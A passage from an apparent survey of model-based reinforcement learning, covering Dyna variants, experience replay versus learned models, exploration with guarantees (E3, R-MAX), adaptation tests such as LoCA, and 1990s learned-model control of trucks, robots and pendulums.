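It can help to simulate actions that look bad. *Dyna-H* (Santos, Martín H. and colleagues, 2011) studied path-finding for computer games, using an agent that simulates the action leading farthest from the goal at each step. If the model has no entry for that action, the agent jumps to a random stored state-action pair. This agent learned faster than Q-learning and Dyna-Q in all the paper's experiments, but unlike them it needs a measure of how bad each action is, such as the distance to the goal.

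### Working backwards through features

A queue of states only makes sense when values are stored in a table. When a vector of features describes each state, Sutton and colleagues put the features on the queue instead. When a feature's weight changes, the agent uses the matrix F of their linear model to find which features tend to come before it, and updates the weights of those features next. Their convergence theorem shows that the choice of starting points affects only the speed of planning, so this ordering is safe.

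They tested two forms of the queue. The form based on the 1993 algorithms adds the predecessors of the features the agent has just encountered. The other, adapted from work by McMahan and Gordon (2005), adds the encountered features and updates all of a feature's predecessors when that feature is taken off the queue. On a chain of 98 states described by 25 features, both generally learned faster than the model-free rule. On Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, only McMahan and Gordon's form beat the model-free rule. That form also makes many more updates for the same setting of *K*, though it tended to run faster overall.

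The theory is weaker when the agent is also improving its policy. The model then has a separate matrix and reward vector for each action, and the theorem covers the evaluation of any one policy, provided the combined model is stable. It doesn't show that learning converges when every change in the values also changes the policy. In the one experiment of this kind, also on Mountain Car, planning sped up learning at first but had no clear advantage in the second half. Sutton and colleagues noted that with linear models, linear values and one-step updates, learning with and without planning should perform equally well in the long run. They saw rapid adaptation to new problems as the benefit of models.

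### Replaying stored data

Better search control helps an agent learn more from its past data, but an agent can also reuse that data without a model. In 1992 Long-Ji Lin described *experience replay*, in which the agent stores its transitions and later applies the learning rule to them again. DQN, the neural-network version of Q-learning that learned to play Atari video games from screen images, relies on experience replay.

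With a table and a deterministic world, replay and Dyna-Q are almost the same algorithm. Dyna-Q looks up the stored reward and next state for a state-action pair it has tried before, and replay retrieves a transition with the same reward and next state. They differ mainly in how often they draw each pair. Dyna-Q stores a pair once however often the agent has tried it, while a replay memory stores every occurrence, so random draws from the memory favour pairs the agent has tried often.

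When the same action in the same state can lead to different outcomes, replay behaves like a model that counts outcomes, because random draws from the memory produce each one in proportion to how often the agent observed it. When the environment changes, Dyna-Q overwrites its old entry the first time the agent observes the new outcome, but a replay memory keeps supplying the old transitions until the agent deletes them.

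van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, turned this likeness into an argument against a common use of learned models. Suppose a model reproduces every observed transition perfectly, and the agent uses it only to repeat those transitions. The updates are then identical to replay. A parametric model, such as a neural network with a fixed number of adjustable weights, will be less than perfect, so there is little reason to expect it to do better from the same starting states.

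The argument leaves open one possible advantage of a model over replay. A model can predict the result of an action that the agent did not take in a state it has visited, which a replay memory cannot do. Experiments are needed to show whether these extra predictions help much.

Replay usually requires less computation, since retrieving a transition is far less work than predicting a screen image with a large network. But it can require much more memory. Every stored transition takes up space, and an agent that deletes old ones loses them completely, whereas a parametric model may stay accurate at a fixed and fairly small size.

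### One-step Dyna on Atari games

Holland, Talvitie and Bowling (2018), in *The Effect of Planning Shape on Dyna-style Planning in High-dimensional State Spaces*, measured the benefit of simulated steps in the most favourable case, where the model is perfect. They combined DQN with Dyna and used a copy of the Atari emulator as the model. After each real step, the agent drew 100 states from its last 10,000, chose an action in each with its current policy, and simulated one step. It trained on 100,000 real frames, for a total of about 10 million including simulated ones.

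This agent easily beat DQN trained on the same 100,000 real frames. But it also made 100 times as many updates, so Holland and colleagues also compared it with a DQN that had the same real data and made the same number of updates, all of them on replayed transitions. In five of the six games, one-step Dyna did little better than this second DQN, and model error can't be the reason, because the model had no error. Most of Dyna's gain over the first DQN had come from updating more often, which doesn't require a model.

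The shape of the planning, meaning the number and length of the rollouts, made a large difference. At a fixed rate of about 100 simulated steps per real step, the agent could make 100 rollouts of one step, 10 rollouts of 10, or a single rollout of 100. One-step rollouts gave the worst score in every game. Longer ones clearly beat DQN with extra updates and came close to DQN trained on 10 million real frames. Long rollouts under the current policy can reach situations the agent has never seen, whereas a single step from a familiar state usually leads to another familiar one. The pattern held when Holland and colleagues replaced the neural network with a linear value function.

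Results with learned models were more mixed, because small errors accumulate over a long rollout. With a network trained in advance on expert play, rollouts of intermediate length usually worked best; in the game Asterix, the best setting was 10 rollouts of 10 steps. In Space Invaders, the model had trouble predicting the bullets, which are small but essential to the score, and planning failed to beat extra updates. When the agent had to learn its model during training, planning consistently beat extra updates in only three of the six games. A later neural-network method, MBPO, relies on short rollouts that branch from real states.

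### Replay against a learned model

In 2019 Kaiser and colleagues presented SimPLe, which trains its policy entirely on steps simulated by a neural network that predicts Atari screens. It learned from about 100,000 interactions per game, or about two hours of play. It used far less data than Rainbow DQN, an improved DQN that relies on replay, and this looked like strong evidence for learned models.

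Van Hasselt and colleagues pointed out that Rainbow's settings had been chosen for 50 million interactions, and retuned it for 100,000. The new version replayed a batch of 32 transitions after every interaction instead of every fourth, began replaying much earlier, and used rewards from 20 successive steps in each update instead of three. On the same 26 games, it matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 interactions and was about 25% ahead at 100,000. It scored higher than SimPLe in 17 of the games. It drew 3.2 million transitions from memory, while SimPLe generated 15.2 million with its network.

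The experiment overturns the claim that SimPLe's data efficiency required a model, but it is weaker evidence that replay beats models in general. Rainbow and SimPLe differ in many ways besides their source of extra training data, and the longer multi-step returns alone spread reward information to earlier states much faster than one-step updates do. Holland and colleagues' test is better controlled, since their agents shared the same learning rule and made the same number of updates.

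A learned model can also make training unstable where replay would not. Van Hasselt and colleagues illustrated this with two states whose values are estimated as w and 2w, where w is a single weight. No step earns a reward, so the correct weight is zero. Suppose each state leads to either one with equal probability and γ is 0.99. If w is 1 and the agent simulates only from state 1, its target for that state is 0.99 × 1.5, or 1.485. Raising w towards this target also raises the value of state 2, which raises the next target, and the weight grows without limit. This happens whenever more than about 68% of the simulated steps start in state 1.

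The weight grows even though the model in this example is exactly right, because the model often leads to state 2 but the agent rarely updates from there. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved that replaying complete episodes at random avoids this problem for linear value functions, because each state then appears in the same proportion as a starting point and as a destination. The example is consistent with the linear Dyna theorem, which requires F to be at most 1. A one-feature model fitted only to steps from state 1 would have an F of 1.5. Simulated steps can make the weights grow in this way but do not always do so, and SimPLe trained stably.

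### What stored transitions can't supply

Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed two better uses for a model. One is to search ahead from the current state when choosing an action. Replay can't do this because the memory rarely contains that exact state, and even more rarely the alternatives that follow from it. In a small grid of four rooms, an agent that searched deeper before each move needed fewer steps to complete 100 trials. Model errors also do less damage when the model is used this way. If the model predicts a shortcut that doesn't exist, the agent goes there, finds a wall and corrects the model, without training its values on the imaginary route.

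The other use is to simulate backwards, predicting which state and action might have led to a state the agent has visited. If the prediction is wrong, the update changes the value of a state that may not exist, whereas a wrong forward prediction corrupts the value of a real one. In the four rooms, backward simulation learned faster than forward simulation, both with deterministic moves and when a fifth of the moves did not go as intended. With deterministic moves, it kept pace with replay early on but ended slightly behind, possibly because the likely predecessors of a state depend on the policy, and the agent's early wandering influenced the model for too long.

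An agent can also build its model out of the stored transitions themselves. *Organizing Experience*, a 2018 paper by Pan and colleagues, introduced a version of Dyna that does this for continuous states. This version clearly outperformed earlier attempts such as linear Dyna, and remained robust in some cases where replay failed. Such models can match replay at stored states and interpolate between them elsewhere. But interpolation requires a measure of how similar two states are, and a good one is hard to define for states as complex as screen images.

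## What happens when the model is out of date or incomplete

A learned model records what the agent has seen so far. It can be incomplete because the agent has never tried some actions, or out of date because the world has changed since the agent collected its data. The harm an error does depends largely on whether it makes the model too optimistic or too pessimistic.

In a lecture on Dyna in *RL*, Rhodes (2020) calls a model optimistic if it predicts too much reward along some route and pessimistic if it predicts too little. When the model is optimistic, planning leads the agent to follow the route, and the real transitions correct the model. When it is pessimistic, the agent stays away and gets no correcting data, so the error can last forever, however much the agent plans. The robot that gave up jumping after one failed attempt had a pessimistic model.

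### Two mazes that change

Sutton tested both cases in 1990, using mazes that changed partway through. He compared three agents, each making ten simulated steps per real step: Dyna-AHC, a Dyna-Q agent that always took the action with the highest Q-value, and Dyna-Q+, which adds an exploration bonus.

In the blocking task, a short path to the goal closed after 1,000 real steps and a longer one opened. In results averaged over 50 runs, both Dyna-Q agents reliably found the longer path after about 800 steps. Dyna-AHC received almost no reward in the 2,000 steps after the change, probably because it simulates only actions its current policy would choose, and by then its policy strongly favoured the old path.

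Even the Dyna-Q agents are slow to get around the wall, taking 800 steps. An agent corrects the false entry in its model as soon as it walks into the wall, but the values it computed earlier take longer to fall. Each cell on the old route still has neighbours with high values, so with γ at 0.9 a full sweep of backups lowers the values by only a tenth. It takes 21 sweeps to bring a value of 0.9 below 0.1. In a maze with about 190 state-action pairs, ten simulated steps per real step make roughly one sweep every 19 real steps, so this decline alone would take about 400 steps.

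In the shortcut task, only a long path was available for the first 3,000 steps. A shortcut then opened, and the long path stayed open. Only Dyna-Q+ found the shortcut. The other two agents kept earning reward at the same rate as before, so nothing in their experience contradicted their models.

### A bonus for old information

Dyna-Q+ keeps a count n(s, a) of the real steps since the agent last tried action a in state s. It adds a bonus to the Q-learning update that grows with the square root of this count:

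$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \Big[ r + \varepsilon\sqrt{n(s,a)} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \Big]$$

The constant ε sets how strongly the agent favours actions it hasn't tried recently.

In state 1 of the five-state corridor, the known route is worth 0.729, while in the model the untried door earns nothing and leaves the agent where it is. Only a real attempt resets the count n, so in simulation the agent can collect the same bonus, ε√n, repeatedly. The door's planned value is therefore ε√n/(1 − γ), or ten times the bonus. If ε is 0.001, that value passes 0.729 after about 5,300 steps. The agent then tries the door, earns the reward and corrects its model.

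Planning also carries the bonus back to distant states. Suppose the door is at the end of a side passage ten moves long, and the agent has not entered the passage for 10,000 steps. With the bonus in the update, every action in the passage has a bonus of 0.1, and the door is worth 1. One move before the door, the value is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1. The same calculation gives 1 at every step back to the entrance, so the agent makes the whole trip. A rule that favoured the door only when the agent stood in front of it would have no effect, since the agent never goes there.

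In both mazes, Dyna-Q+ also learned the original path faster than the other agents. Its exploration bonus lets planning direct the agent towards unexplored parts of the maze before it first reaches the goal.

The drawback of Dyna-Q+ is that it never stops checking for changes. If the door in the corridor is locked, the agent will try it again about every 5,300 steps for as long as it runs. Halving ε makes the agent check a quarter as often, but it then takes four times as long to discover a real change. In the shortcut task, Dyna-Q+ earned reward at a slightly lower rate than the other agents before the shortcut opened, and Sutton concluded that it would eventually do worse than plain Dyna-Q in a world that never changes. The best ε depends on how often the world changes, and the agent starts without that information. Sutton suggested that a second learning process could adjust ε.

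### Optimism with a guarantee

The bonus came with no proof that it would find a good policy in a reasonable time. Random exploration can be very slow. In Whitehead's chain, only one of A actions leads forward in each of S states, and all the others lead back to the start. Finding a good policy there may take on the order of A^S explorations, according to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning*. For four actions and ten states, that is about a million.

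In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, Kearns and Singh (2002) showed that an agent can do much better by planning its exploration. The number of real steps their algorithm needs grows only polynomially with the number of states N and the planning horizon T. The agent has to travel to a state to learn about it, whereas their 1998 analysis let it sample any state at will.

The E³ algorithm ("Explicit Explore or Exploit") treats a state as *known* once the agent has tried every action there often enough to estimate the results accurately. In any other state, the agent takes the action it has tried least there. When it reaches a known state, it plans with a model that contains only the known states, plus one extra state that stands for everything else.

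The proof has two cases, depending on where the best policy over the next T steps in the real world earns its reward. If it earns nearly all its reward inside the known states, the agent can use its own model to find a policy about as good. Otherwise, the best policy must have a substantial chance of leaving the known states. If every policy that stays inside them falls short of the best by more than α, that chance is at least α/G, where G is the largest possible return over T steps. The agent can then plan a route out with at least the same chance of success.

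The agent therefore always has either a near-optimal policy or an efficient way to learn something new. It can learn something new only a limited number of times, because each of the N states becomes known after a fixed number of visits. The agent may never need to model the whole world, since it can stop exploring once the known states allow a good enough policy. The proof also relies on the simulation lemma, which guarantees that the model of the known states is accurate enough for planning.

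*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) introduced R-MAX, which replaces the two kinds of plan with one. At first, every action in its model leads to an imaginary state that gives the maximum reward forever. Once the agent has tried an action often enough, the model uses the observed frequencies for that action instead. The agent follows the best policy for the current model.

An agent following that policy either reaches an action it doesn't know well and learns something, or stays among familiar actions, where the model is accurate, and earns about as much as the model predicts. That prediction is at least about as high as the best real return, because the model's only large errors are overestimates. The agent doesn't have to decide whether it is exploring or exploiting, so R-MAX can also handle games in which an opponent can block exploration. Brafman and Tennenholtz cite Dyna's bonus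 and the exploration rule in prioritized sweeping as earlier uses of optimism that lacked this kind of justification.

The guarantees are far from practical, because R-MAX has to try each action about (4NTR/ε)³ times before treating it as known, where R is the maximum reward and ε is now the acceptable loss in average reward per step. For a maze of 47 cells with T at 14, R at 1 and ε at 0.01, that is about 18 quadrillion tries of each action, although one would be enough if moves always had the same result. Kearns and Singh acknowledged that their own bounds were far too large to show practical relevance, but expected better performance on natural problems. But Rao and Whiteson report that R-MAX performs poorly in practice, because it explores randomly within each state until it has learned that state's entries with confidence.

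A bound that is polynomial in the number of states also helps little when that number is very large. A robot arm with six joints has at least 12 state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint. Dividing each variable's range into ten intervals gives at least a trillion states, and the agent has to learn about each state separately.

Both proofs also assume that the environment doesn't change. Once R-MAX has learned that a wall blocks a route, it doesn't test the wall again, so it would miss Sutton's shortcut just as plain Dyna-Q did. Dyna-Q+ keeps checking for such changes, though it has no comparable guarantee.

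### Whether new information reaches the whole policy

After noticing a change, an agent still has to work out what it means for states elsewhere. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test of this ability called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA). Neuroscientists use similar tests to detect model-based behaviour in people and rodents.

The agent first learns a task with two goals at opposite ends of the state space. The reward is 4 for reaching goal 1 and 2 for reaching goal 2, so from most states the best policy is to go to goal 1. The reward for goal 1 then drops to 1, and the agent practises only in a small zone around goal 1, which it cannot leave. An agent that plans well should now go to goal 2 from almost anywhere else, even though it has not visited those places since the change. The agent then trains on the full task, and the *LoCA regret* is the number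 of additional training steps, weighted by the share of test trials in which the agent still fails to reach goal 2.

On a 25-by-4 grid, an agent that learned a table model and ran value iteration had zero regret, even when it learned its model ten times more slowly. Q-learning had a regret of about 39,500 steps, and Sarsa(λ), a model-free method that spreads each reward over many earlier steps, had a regret of about 14,900.

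Having a model was not enough by itself. Van Seijen and colleagues also compared models that predict one, two or five steps ahead:

| Model predicts | Regret when learning the new task from scratch | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step ahead | 42,980 | 1,680 |
| 2 steps ahead | 40,250 | 24,870 |
| 5 steps ahead | 34,510 | 34,770 |

The five-step model was the best for learning a single task but the worst for adapting. Its predictions depended on the actions the agent took during those five steps, so it had learned the old policy along with the dynamics. A one-step model, like Dyna's, predicts the result of a single action, which doesn't depend on what the agent does next.

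Van Seijen and colleagues also tested MuZero, a neural-network method that searches ahead with a learned model and had achieved record scores on Atari games. On a version of Mountain Car with two goals, its best LoCA regret was about 2,240 steps, compared with 7,300 for the model-free method Sarsa(λ). MuZero did clearly better but still needed retraining, even on this simple task.

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) simplified the test in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. They measured performance from all starting states while the agent was still confined to the zone, and checked only whether it was close to optimal. Three tabular planners learned the first task about equally well, but only the one that backed up randomly chosen states with a one-step model adapted. The planner with a two-step model failed, and so did the one that backed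 up only its current state, because it never updated states outside the zone. Both mostly wandered back and forth and earned nothing. Sarsa(λ) scored higher than either because it still went to goal 1 and collected the reduced reward.

Random backups had looked wasteful in a fixed maze. Here they were what spread the news to places the agent no longer visited.

### Stale data and forgotten data

Wan and colleagues then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, which learn neural-network models from images. PlaNet uses its model to search for good actions, while DreamerV2 trains a policy on simulated steps. Each controlled a two-jointed arm that could reach for either of two targets. Both learned the first task well but failed to adapt when the reward changed.

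These agents train their models on transitions from a replay memory, which causes problems whether the memory is large or small. A large memory still holds many transitions with the old reward. If the memory is small, or the agent empties it when the task changes, new data from the zone soon fills it. The network then loses accuracy everywhere else, because adjusting its weights to fit the new data also alters its other predictions, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*. Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) later tested DreamerV2 in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*. With a large memory, the model predicted a reward of about 2.5 at goal 1, where the true reward was now 1. With a small memory, it correctly predicted about 1 there but had completely forgotten the reward at goal 2.

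A tabular model avoids the dilemma, and linear models can come close if each state activates only a few features. Wan and colleagues tried the linear Dyna method of Sutton, Szepesvári and colleagues on Mountain Car, and it failed to adapt. It succeeded once they started the simulated steps from the feature vectors of states the agent had visited, instead of from single features. The policy was also changing in this experiment, so the 2012 convergence theorem, which covers only a fixed policy, doesn't apply. A neural-network version of the same method still failed, even with the best settings Wan and colleagues found.

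Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues kept the neural networks but changed which data the agent deletes. When a new transition arrives and the memory already holds enough transitions from nearby states, the agent removes the oldest of those rather than the oldest in the whole memory. Old rewards around goal 1 soon disappear from the memory, while data about the rest of the world remains. The agent judges which states are close using a separate network, trained beforehand to place states near each other if one action leads from one to the other.

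With this change, neural-network versions of Dyna-Q, PlaNet and DreamerV2 all adapted. The change also saved memory. On Mountain Car, the Dyna-Q agent kept about 30,000 transitions, while the best conventional version kept all 4.5 million and still failed to adapt.

These tests were fairly easy in other respects. Only the reward changed, random behaviour was enough to explore the state space, and the arm could reach a target in about 25 actions. If a wall moved, the distances between states would change too, and the agent would have to relearn which states are close. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) again found that standard PlaNet and Dreamer agents failed to adapt on the arm task and proposed partial models as another remedy.

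### Learning a model online

Forgetting can damage a model even when the environment stays the same. As an agent improves, it spends more of its time on good routes and stops collecting data elsewhere. A neural network that trains only on recent data then becomes inaccurate in places the agent explored earlier, and planning spreads the errors.

In *Locality Sensitive Sparse Encoding for Learning World Models Online*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2024) compared Dyna agents that differed only in how they learned their models. In a grid maze, agents with neural models had almost no success unless they kept retraining those models on all their past data. On continuous control tasks, an agent whose neural model trained only on the latest batch of data performed worse than an agent with no model.

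Their alternative is a linear model with a very large number of features, of which only a few are active at a time. In one configuration, each group of 1,000 features has at most eight that are not zero. The agent keeps two running sums that summarise all its past transitions:

$$A = \sum_t \phi_t \phi_t^{\top}, \qquad B = \sum_t \phi_t y_t^{\top}$$

Here φ is the feature vector for a state and action, and y is the change in state that followed. The weights that best fit all the data are A⁻¹B. After each real step, the agent recalculates only the weights of the active features, so the computation per step doesn't grow with the amount of data. It doesn't need to store old transitions, but A can have up to a million entries for 1,000 features.

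Across six tasks, this model matched or beat neural networks that retrained on all the data. Liu and colleagues did not test it on images or on very high-dimensional systems such as a simulated humanoid, which they expected to be difficult for a linear model.

Remembering everything is also a drawback if the world changes, because the sums give old and new transitions the same weight. If a goal gave a reward of 4 on the first thousand visits and 1 on the next thousand, a model that learned rewards this way would predict 2.5. Liu and colleagues' reinforcement learning tasks kept the same dynamics and rewards throughout, so they show that the method prevents forgetting, but not that it can discard outdated information.

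## Learned models for robots and pendulums in the 1990s

Most of the agents described so far move between the cells of a grid, so their models can list what each action did in each cell. A pendulum or a robot arm needs a different kind of model because its angles, speeds and motor forces vary continuously. It almost never returns to exactly the same state, so a table of past transitions would rarely include the state and action whose outcome the agent needs to predict.

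Dividing each variable into intervals only works for small systems. Atkeson, Moore and Schaal point out in *Locally Weighted Learning for Control* (1997) that a robot with more than about eight degrees of freedom could not enter every significantly different configuration even once in its lifetime. The model therefore has to generalise from the transitions the agent has seen to similar ones. Researchers in the 1990s did this in two main ways. Some trained a neural network to imitate the system and used it to work out how to correct the policy. Others stored every transition and fitted a small linear model around each point where they needed a prediction.

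### Passing errors back through a model

In *Neural Networks for Self-Learning Control Systems* (1990), Nguyen and Widrow trained a neural network to back a simulated trailer truck up to a loading dock without pulling forward. The state consisted of the angles of the cab and trailer and the position of the trailer's rear end, and the only action was a steering signal. The truck backed up a short fixed distance at each step until it hit something and stopped. The final position showed how badly the run had gone, but not which steering decisions had caused the error.

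Nguyen and Widrow used a learned model to trace the error back to those decisions:

1. Reverse the truck with random steering, and train a network to predict the next state from the current state and the steering signal. This network is the model.
2. Let a second network, the policy, steer the truck until it stops. Measure the final error in the trailer's position and angle.
3. Pass that error backwards through the model to calculate how the last steering signal affected it, then through the policy to calculate how each weight affected that signal.
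4. Do the same for every earlier step, and change the policy's weights to reduce the error.

In symbols, the model predicts s₍ₜ₊₁₎ = f(sₜ, aₜ), the policy chooses aₜ = π(sₜ; θ) with weights θ, and J is the error after the last step, K. The calculation runs backwards from the end:

$$\lambda_K = \frac{\partial J}{\partial s_K}, \qquad \lambda_t = \Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_t} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_t}\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial s_t}\Big)^{\top} \lambda_{t+1}, \qquad \frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \sum_{t=0}^{K-1} \Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_t}\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial \theta}\Big)^{\top} \lambda_{t+1}$$

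Here λₜ measures how much a small change in the state at step t would change the final error. This is *backpropagation*, the standard way to train a neural network, applied to one long network made of alternating copies of the policy and the model. The truck can't replace the model in step 3 because errors can't be sent backwards through a physical machine.

Suppose the trailer stops 0.4 metres too far to the left, and in the model one more unit of left steering at the last step would have moved it 0.5 metres further left. The squared error rises at a rate of 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4 per unit of left steering, so the policy should steer less to the left. A learner without a model would have to vary its steering at random and keep the variations that worked well.

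Over 16 training lessons, the truck's starting position moved from half a length from the dock to up to two lengths away at awkward angles. By the end, the trailer's typical sideways error was about 3% of a truck length and its angle was off by about 7 degrees. The policy also worked from starting positions not used in training.

The experiment saved design work but didn't reduce the amount of driving needed. Training took about 20,000 runs. At a minute each, these would take a real truck about two weeks of continuous reversing. Nguyen and Widrow took the states in step 2 from the simulated truck and used the learned model only to pass errors back. Prediction errors therefore couldn't build up over a run, but every improvement to the policy required another run of the truck.

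Michael Jordan and David Rumelhart developed a similar approach, called forward modelling, for tasks such as moving a robot's hand to a target when the available commands are joint torques. In 1990, Jürgen Schmidhuber also proposed training a policy through a learned model, and PILCO later calculated gradients through a probabilistic model.

In *Learning to Control an Unstable System with Forward Modeling*, Jordan and Jacobs (1989) extended the approach to delayed outcomes. Like the multi-step models in the LoCA test, a model that predicts an eventual outcome depends on the policy as well as the system, so the agent has to keep training the model and the policy together.

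A model can also predict well and still give useless gradients. Suppose the true rule is s′ = s + a and the agent collects all its data with the policy a = −2s, so the next state is always −s. A model that predicts −s and ignores the action fits this data perfectly, but changing the action has no effect in the model, so the policy never improves. Brody (1991), in *Fast Learning with Predictive Forward Models*, traced a weakness in Jordan and Jacobs's design to redundant inputs of this kind. Adding a second internal model that removed the redundancy made learning to balance a pole on a cart about 50 to 100 times faster. Nguyen and Widrow's random steering avoids the problem because the action doesn't depend on the state.

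### Fitting a new model for each prediction

Locally weighted regression needs no training phase. The agent stores every transition, and when it needs a prediction, it fits a linear model in which nearby transitions count most. Atkeson, Moore and Schaal (1997), in *Locally Weighted Learning*, give the quantity to minimise for a query q, the state and action whose result the agent wants to predict:

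$$C(q) = \sum_i K\big(d(x_i, q)\big)\,\big(x_i^{\top}\beta - y_i\big)^2, \qquad K(d) = e^{-d^2}$$

Each xᵢ is a stored state and action, with a 1 added so that the fit can include a constant. The number yᵢ is one part of what followed, such as the next speed, and d is the distance between xᵢ and q. A transition one unit away from the query has about a third of the weight of one at the query itself, and a transition three units away has about a ten-thousandth. The best coefficients are

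$$\beta = (X^{\top} W X)^{-1} X^{\top} W y$$

where the rows of X are the stored inputs and W is a diagonal matrix of the weights K. The prediction is qᵀβ. The agent then discards β and fits a new model for the next query.

Atkeson and colleagues compare the fit to a rod held by vertical springs, one attached to each data point, with the stiffest springs nearest the query. The slope of the rod also shows how a small change in the state or action would alter the result.

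A new transition improves the model as soon as the agent stores it and doesn't disturb predictions elsewhere, so the method avoids the catastrophic forgetting that affects neural networks. But memory grows in proportion to the data, and each prediction takes longer as transitions accumulate. The method also needs a distance measure, which sets, for instance, how many degrees of angle count as much as one newton of force. The agent can tune this measure by testing how well it predicts each stored transition from the others.

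Atkeson and colleagues used the method on a robot that played billiards on a small table. It sank 75% of its shots after fewer than 100 attempts, although a successful shot required aiming to better than 1% accuracy. The students who built it, including an MIT billiards champion, could do no better. In early shots, when its model predicted no success, the robot chose the aim that seemed most likely to work given the uncertainty of the predictions. After that, it chose aims that the model predicted would succeed. Nearly all its data came from shots that sank the ball or came close.

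Another robot learned *devil sticking*, a form of juggling in which two hand-held sticks bat a third one back and forth. The robot first used an *inverse model*, which predicts the action that leads to a desired result. It managed up to 100 hits in a row, but it needed about 100 carefully prepared initial hits and was prone to repeat its mistakes. When an inverse model suggests a bad action, the result may be so far from the desired one that the new data doesn't change the suggestion. A forward model predicts the result of an action, so a failed attempt corrects the prediction that caused it.

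A later version fitted local linear models and used them to calculate a policy that corrected errors over several hits. It estimated how reliable its predictions were and moved its target closer to the final goal only when they were reliable enough. The robot eventually kept the stick in the air for more than 2,000 hits, or about 15 minutes. Designers still chose the state and action variables and set the penalties for errors and large movements.

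A policy based on one local model can fail once the system leaves the region where that model is accurate. Atkeson and colleagues give the example of the system x′ = 2x + a + x²a, with zero as the target. Near zero, the last term hardly matters, and the best policy for the linear part is about a = −1.618x if errors and effort count equally. But from x = 1, this policy moves the system to −1.24, which is further from the target, because the action has twice as much effect there as in the linear model.

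### A hundredfold saving from generalisation

Atkeson and colleagues combined local models with value iteration for tasks that range over the whole state space. They simulated a puck on a hill too steep for its thruster to climb directly, so the puck first had to back away and build up speed. Two learners divided the puck's position and speed into a grid of 60 by 60 cells and ran value iteration on their models. One model contained only the transitions between cells that the puck had made. The other filled in missing transitions with predictions from locally weighted regression.

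Over 150 trials, the learner with the table model took 26,297 more steps than the best possible policy would have needed, while the learner with the regression model took only 260 more. Both learners planned thoroughly and were given the task's scoring rule in advance, so the hundredfold difference came from generalisation. The table learner treated every unvisited cell as being as good as the goal, and it had to visit many of those cells to correct its estimates.

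The task had no noise and only two state variables, which made it easier than controlling a robot. The value function was still stored in a table, though the model no longer was, and such a table would be far too large for a robot arm with six joints.

### Schaal's pendulum

The standard test for continuous systems was a pendulum with a weak motor. The pendulum starts hanging down and has to reach the upright position and stay there. Schaal's *Learning From Demonstration* used a version in which holding the pendulum horizontal would take about 9.8 newton-metres of torque, but the motor could supply only 5. The agent therefore had to swing it back and forth to build up speed, then slow it down in time to balance. *A Comparison of Direct and Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Atkeson and Santamaría, 1997) used the pendulum to compare those two approaches, and others used it to study demonstrations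 and new learning rules.

Schaal wanted to know which parts of a learner benefit from watching a teacher. The teacher supplied five successful trials from different starting positions, sampled 60 times a second. The learner could use them to initialize its value function, policy or model, which Schaal called priming. It then practised in 60-second trials. If it kept the pendulum in the upper half of the circle for more than 45 seconds, it had learned to swing it up and balance it. Schaal averaged ten learning runs for each condition.

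The basic learner updated a value function from real experience only. It also learned a model, which it needed only to predict the next state when choosing an action. Schaal then built a continuous version of Dyna by adding five simulated trials after every real one and leaving the rest of the learner unchanged.

| Primed with the demonstrations | Real trials only | Five simulated trials after each real one |
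|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Slow | Significantly faster |
| Model | No faster than without priming | Good swing-up and balance after 2 to 3 real trials |
| Policy | Swung the pendulum up at once, but took as long as before to learn to balance | Not tested |

Priming the model made no difference to the basic learner because learning the values took much longer than learning the model. Priming the value function didn't help either. A value function has to be right across the whole state space, and five good trials pass through only a small part of it. The demonstrations were much more useful when the learner could practise on the resulting model, because it could then visit other states in simulation.

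Simulation alone therefore sped up learning, while a primed model without simulation did not. Learning in two to three trials required both simulation and a primed model. That count excludes the teacher's five trials, so the total was seven or eight. Schaal did not test a learner primed with five trials of random movement, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the teacher's skill rather than the additional data.

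Some of the speed may also have come from the reward function Schaal gave the learner. A Dyna agent in a maze can't plan towards the goal until it has found the goal, but Schaal's learner could calculate the reward for any simulated state, including an upright position it had never reached. The basic learner had the same reward function, so this doesn't explain the difference between the two columns, but it makes the two or three trials hard to compare with results from agents that had to discover their rewards.

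A model built from five demonstrations is also risky to practise on, because its predictions are only guesses for movements unlike the teacher's, and Atkeson found that planners tend to exploit a model's errors.

### Balancing a pole on a real arm

Schaal next studied an easier problem, balancing a pole on a moving cart. Near the upright position the system is almost linear, and the best policy is a fixed set of multipliers for the position, angle and speeds. In simulation, a 30-second demonstration was enough for both model-free and model-based learners to succeed on the first trial. A form of Q-learning copied a rough policy from the teacher and improved it to nearly the best possible in about two minutes, without dropping the pole. It needed a starting policy that already kept the pole up, whereas the model-based learner needed only an estimate of the dynamics, from which it could calculate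 the policy.

This difference became important on a real robot arm, where a policy copied from a person could easily let the pole fall. The arm balanced the pole on its finger and tracked it with two cameras. The images arrived about 120 milliseconds late, and the arm didn't carry out its commands exactly. People also rely on memory when they balance a pole, so their actions depend on more than the robot can see.

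The pole's movement depends on how its lower end accelerates, not on who is holding it. A model learned from a person's hand movements therefore also applies to the robot's finger. Schaal used the model to calculate the policy and to predict the pole's current state from the delayed images.

Without a demonstration, the arm needed about 10 to 20 trials before it could reliably balance the pole for more than a minute. After a 30-second demonstration by a person, it succeeded on its first trial. This worked with many different poles and with anyone in the laboratory as the teacher. In a longer test, the arm balanced a pole for over an hour without dropping it.

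Both learners used a model, so the drop from 10 or 20 trials to one measures the effect of the demonstration. Schaal reported no model-free results on the arm, so the experiment doesn't show how many trials the model saved. The robot also started with a known reward function and an estimate of its arm's dynamics, which let it treat its finger's acceleration as the action.

### Using a model only to choose actions

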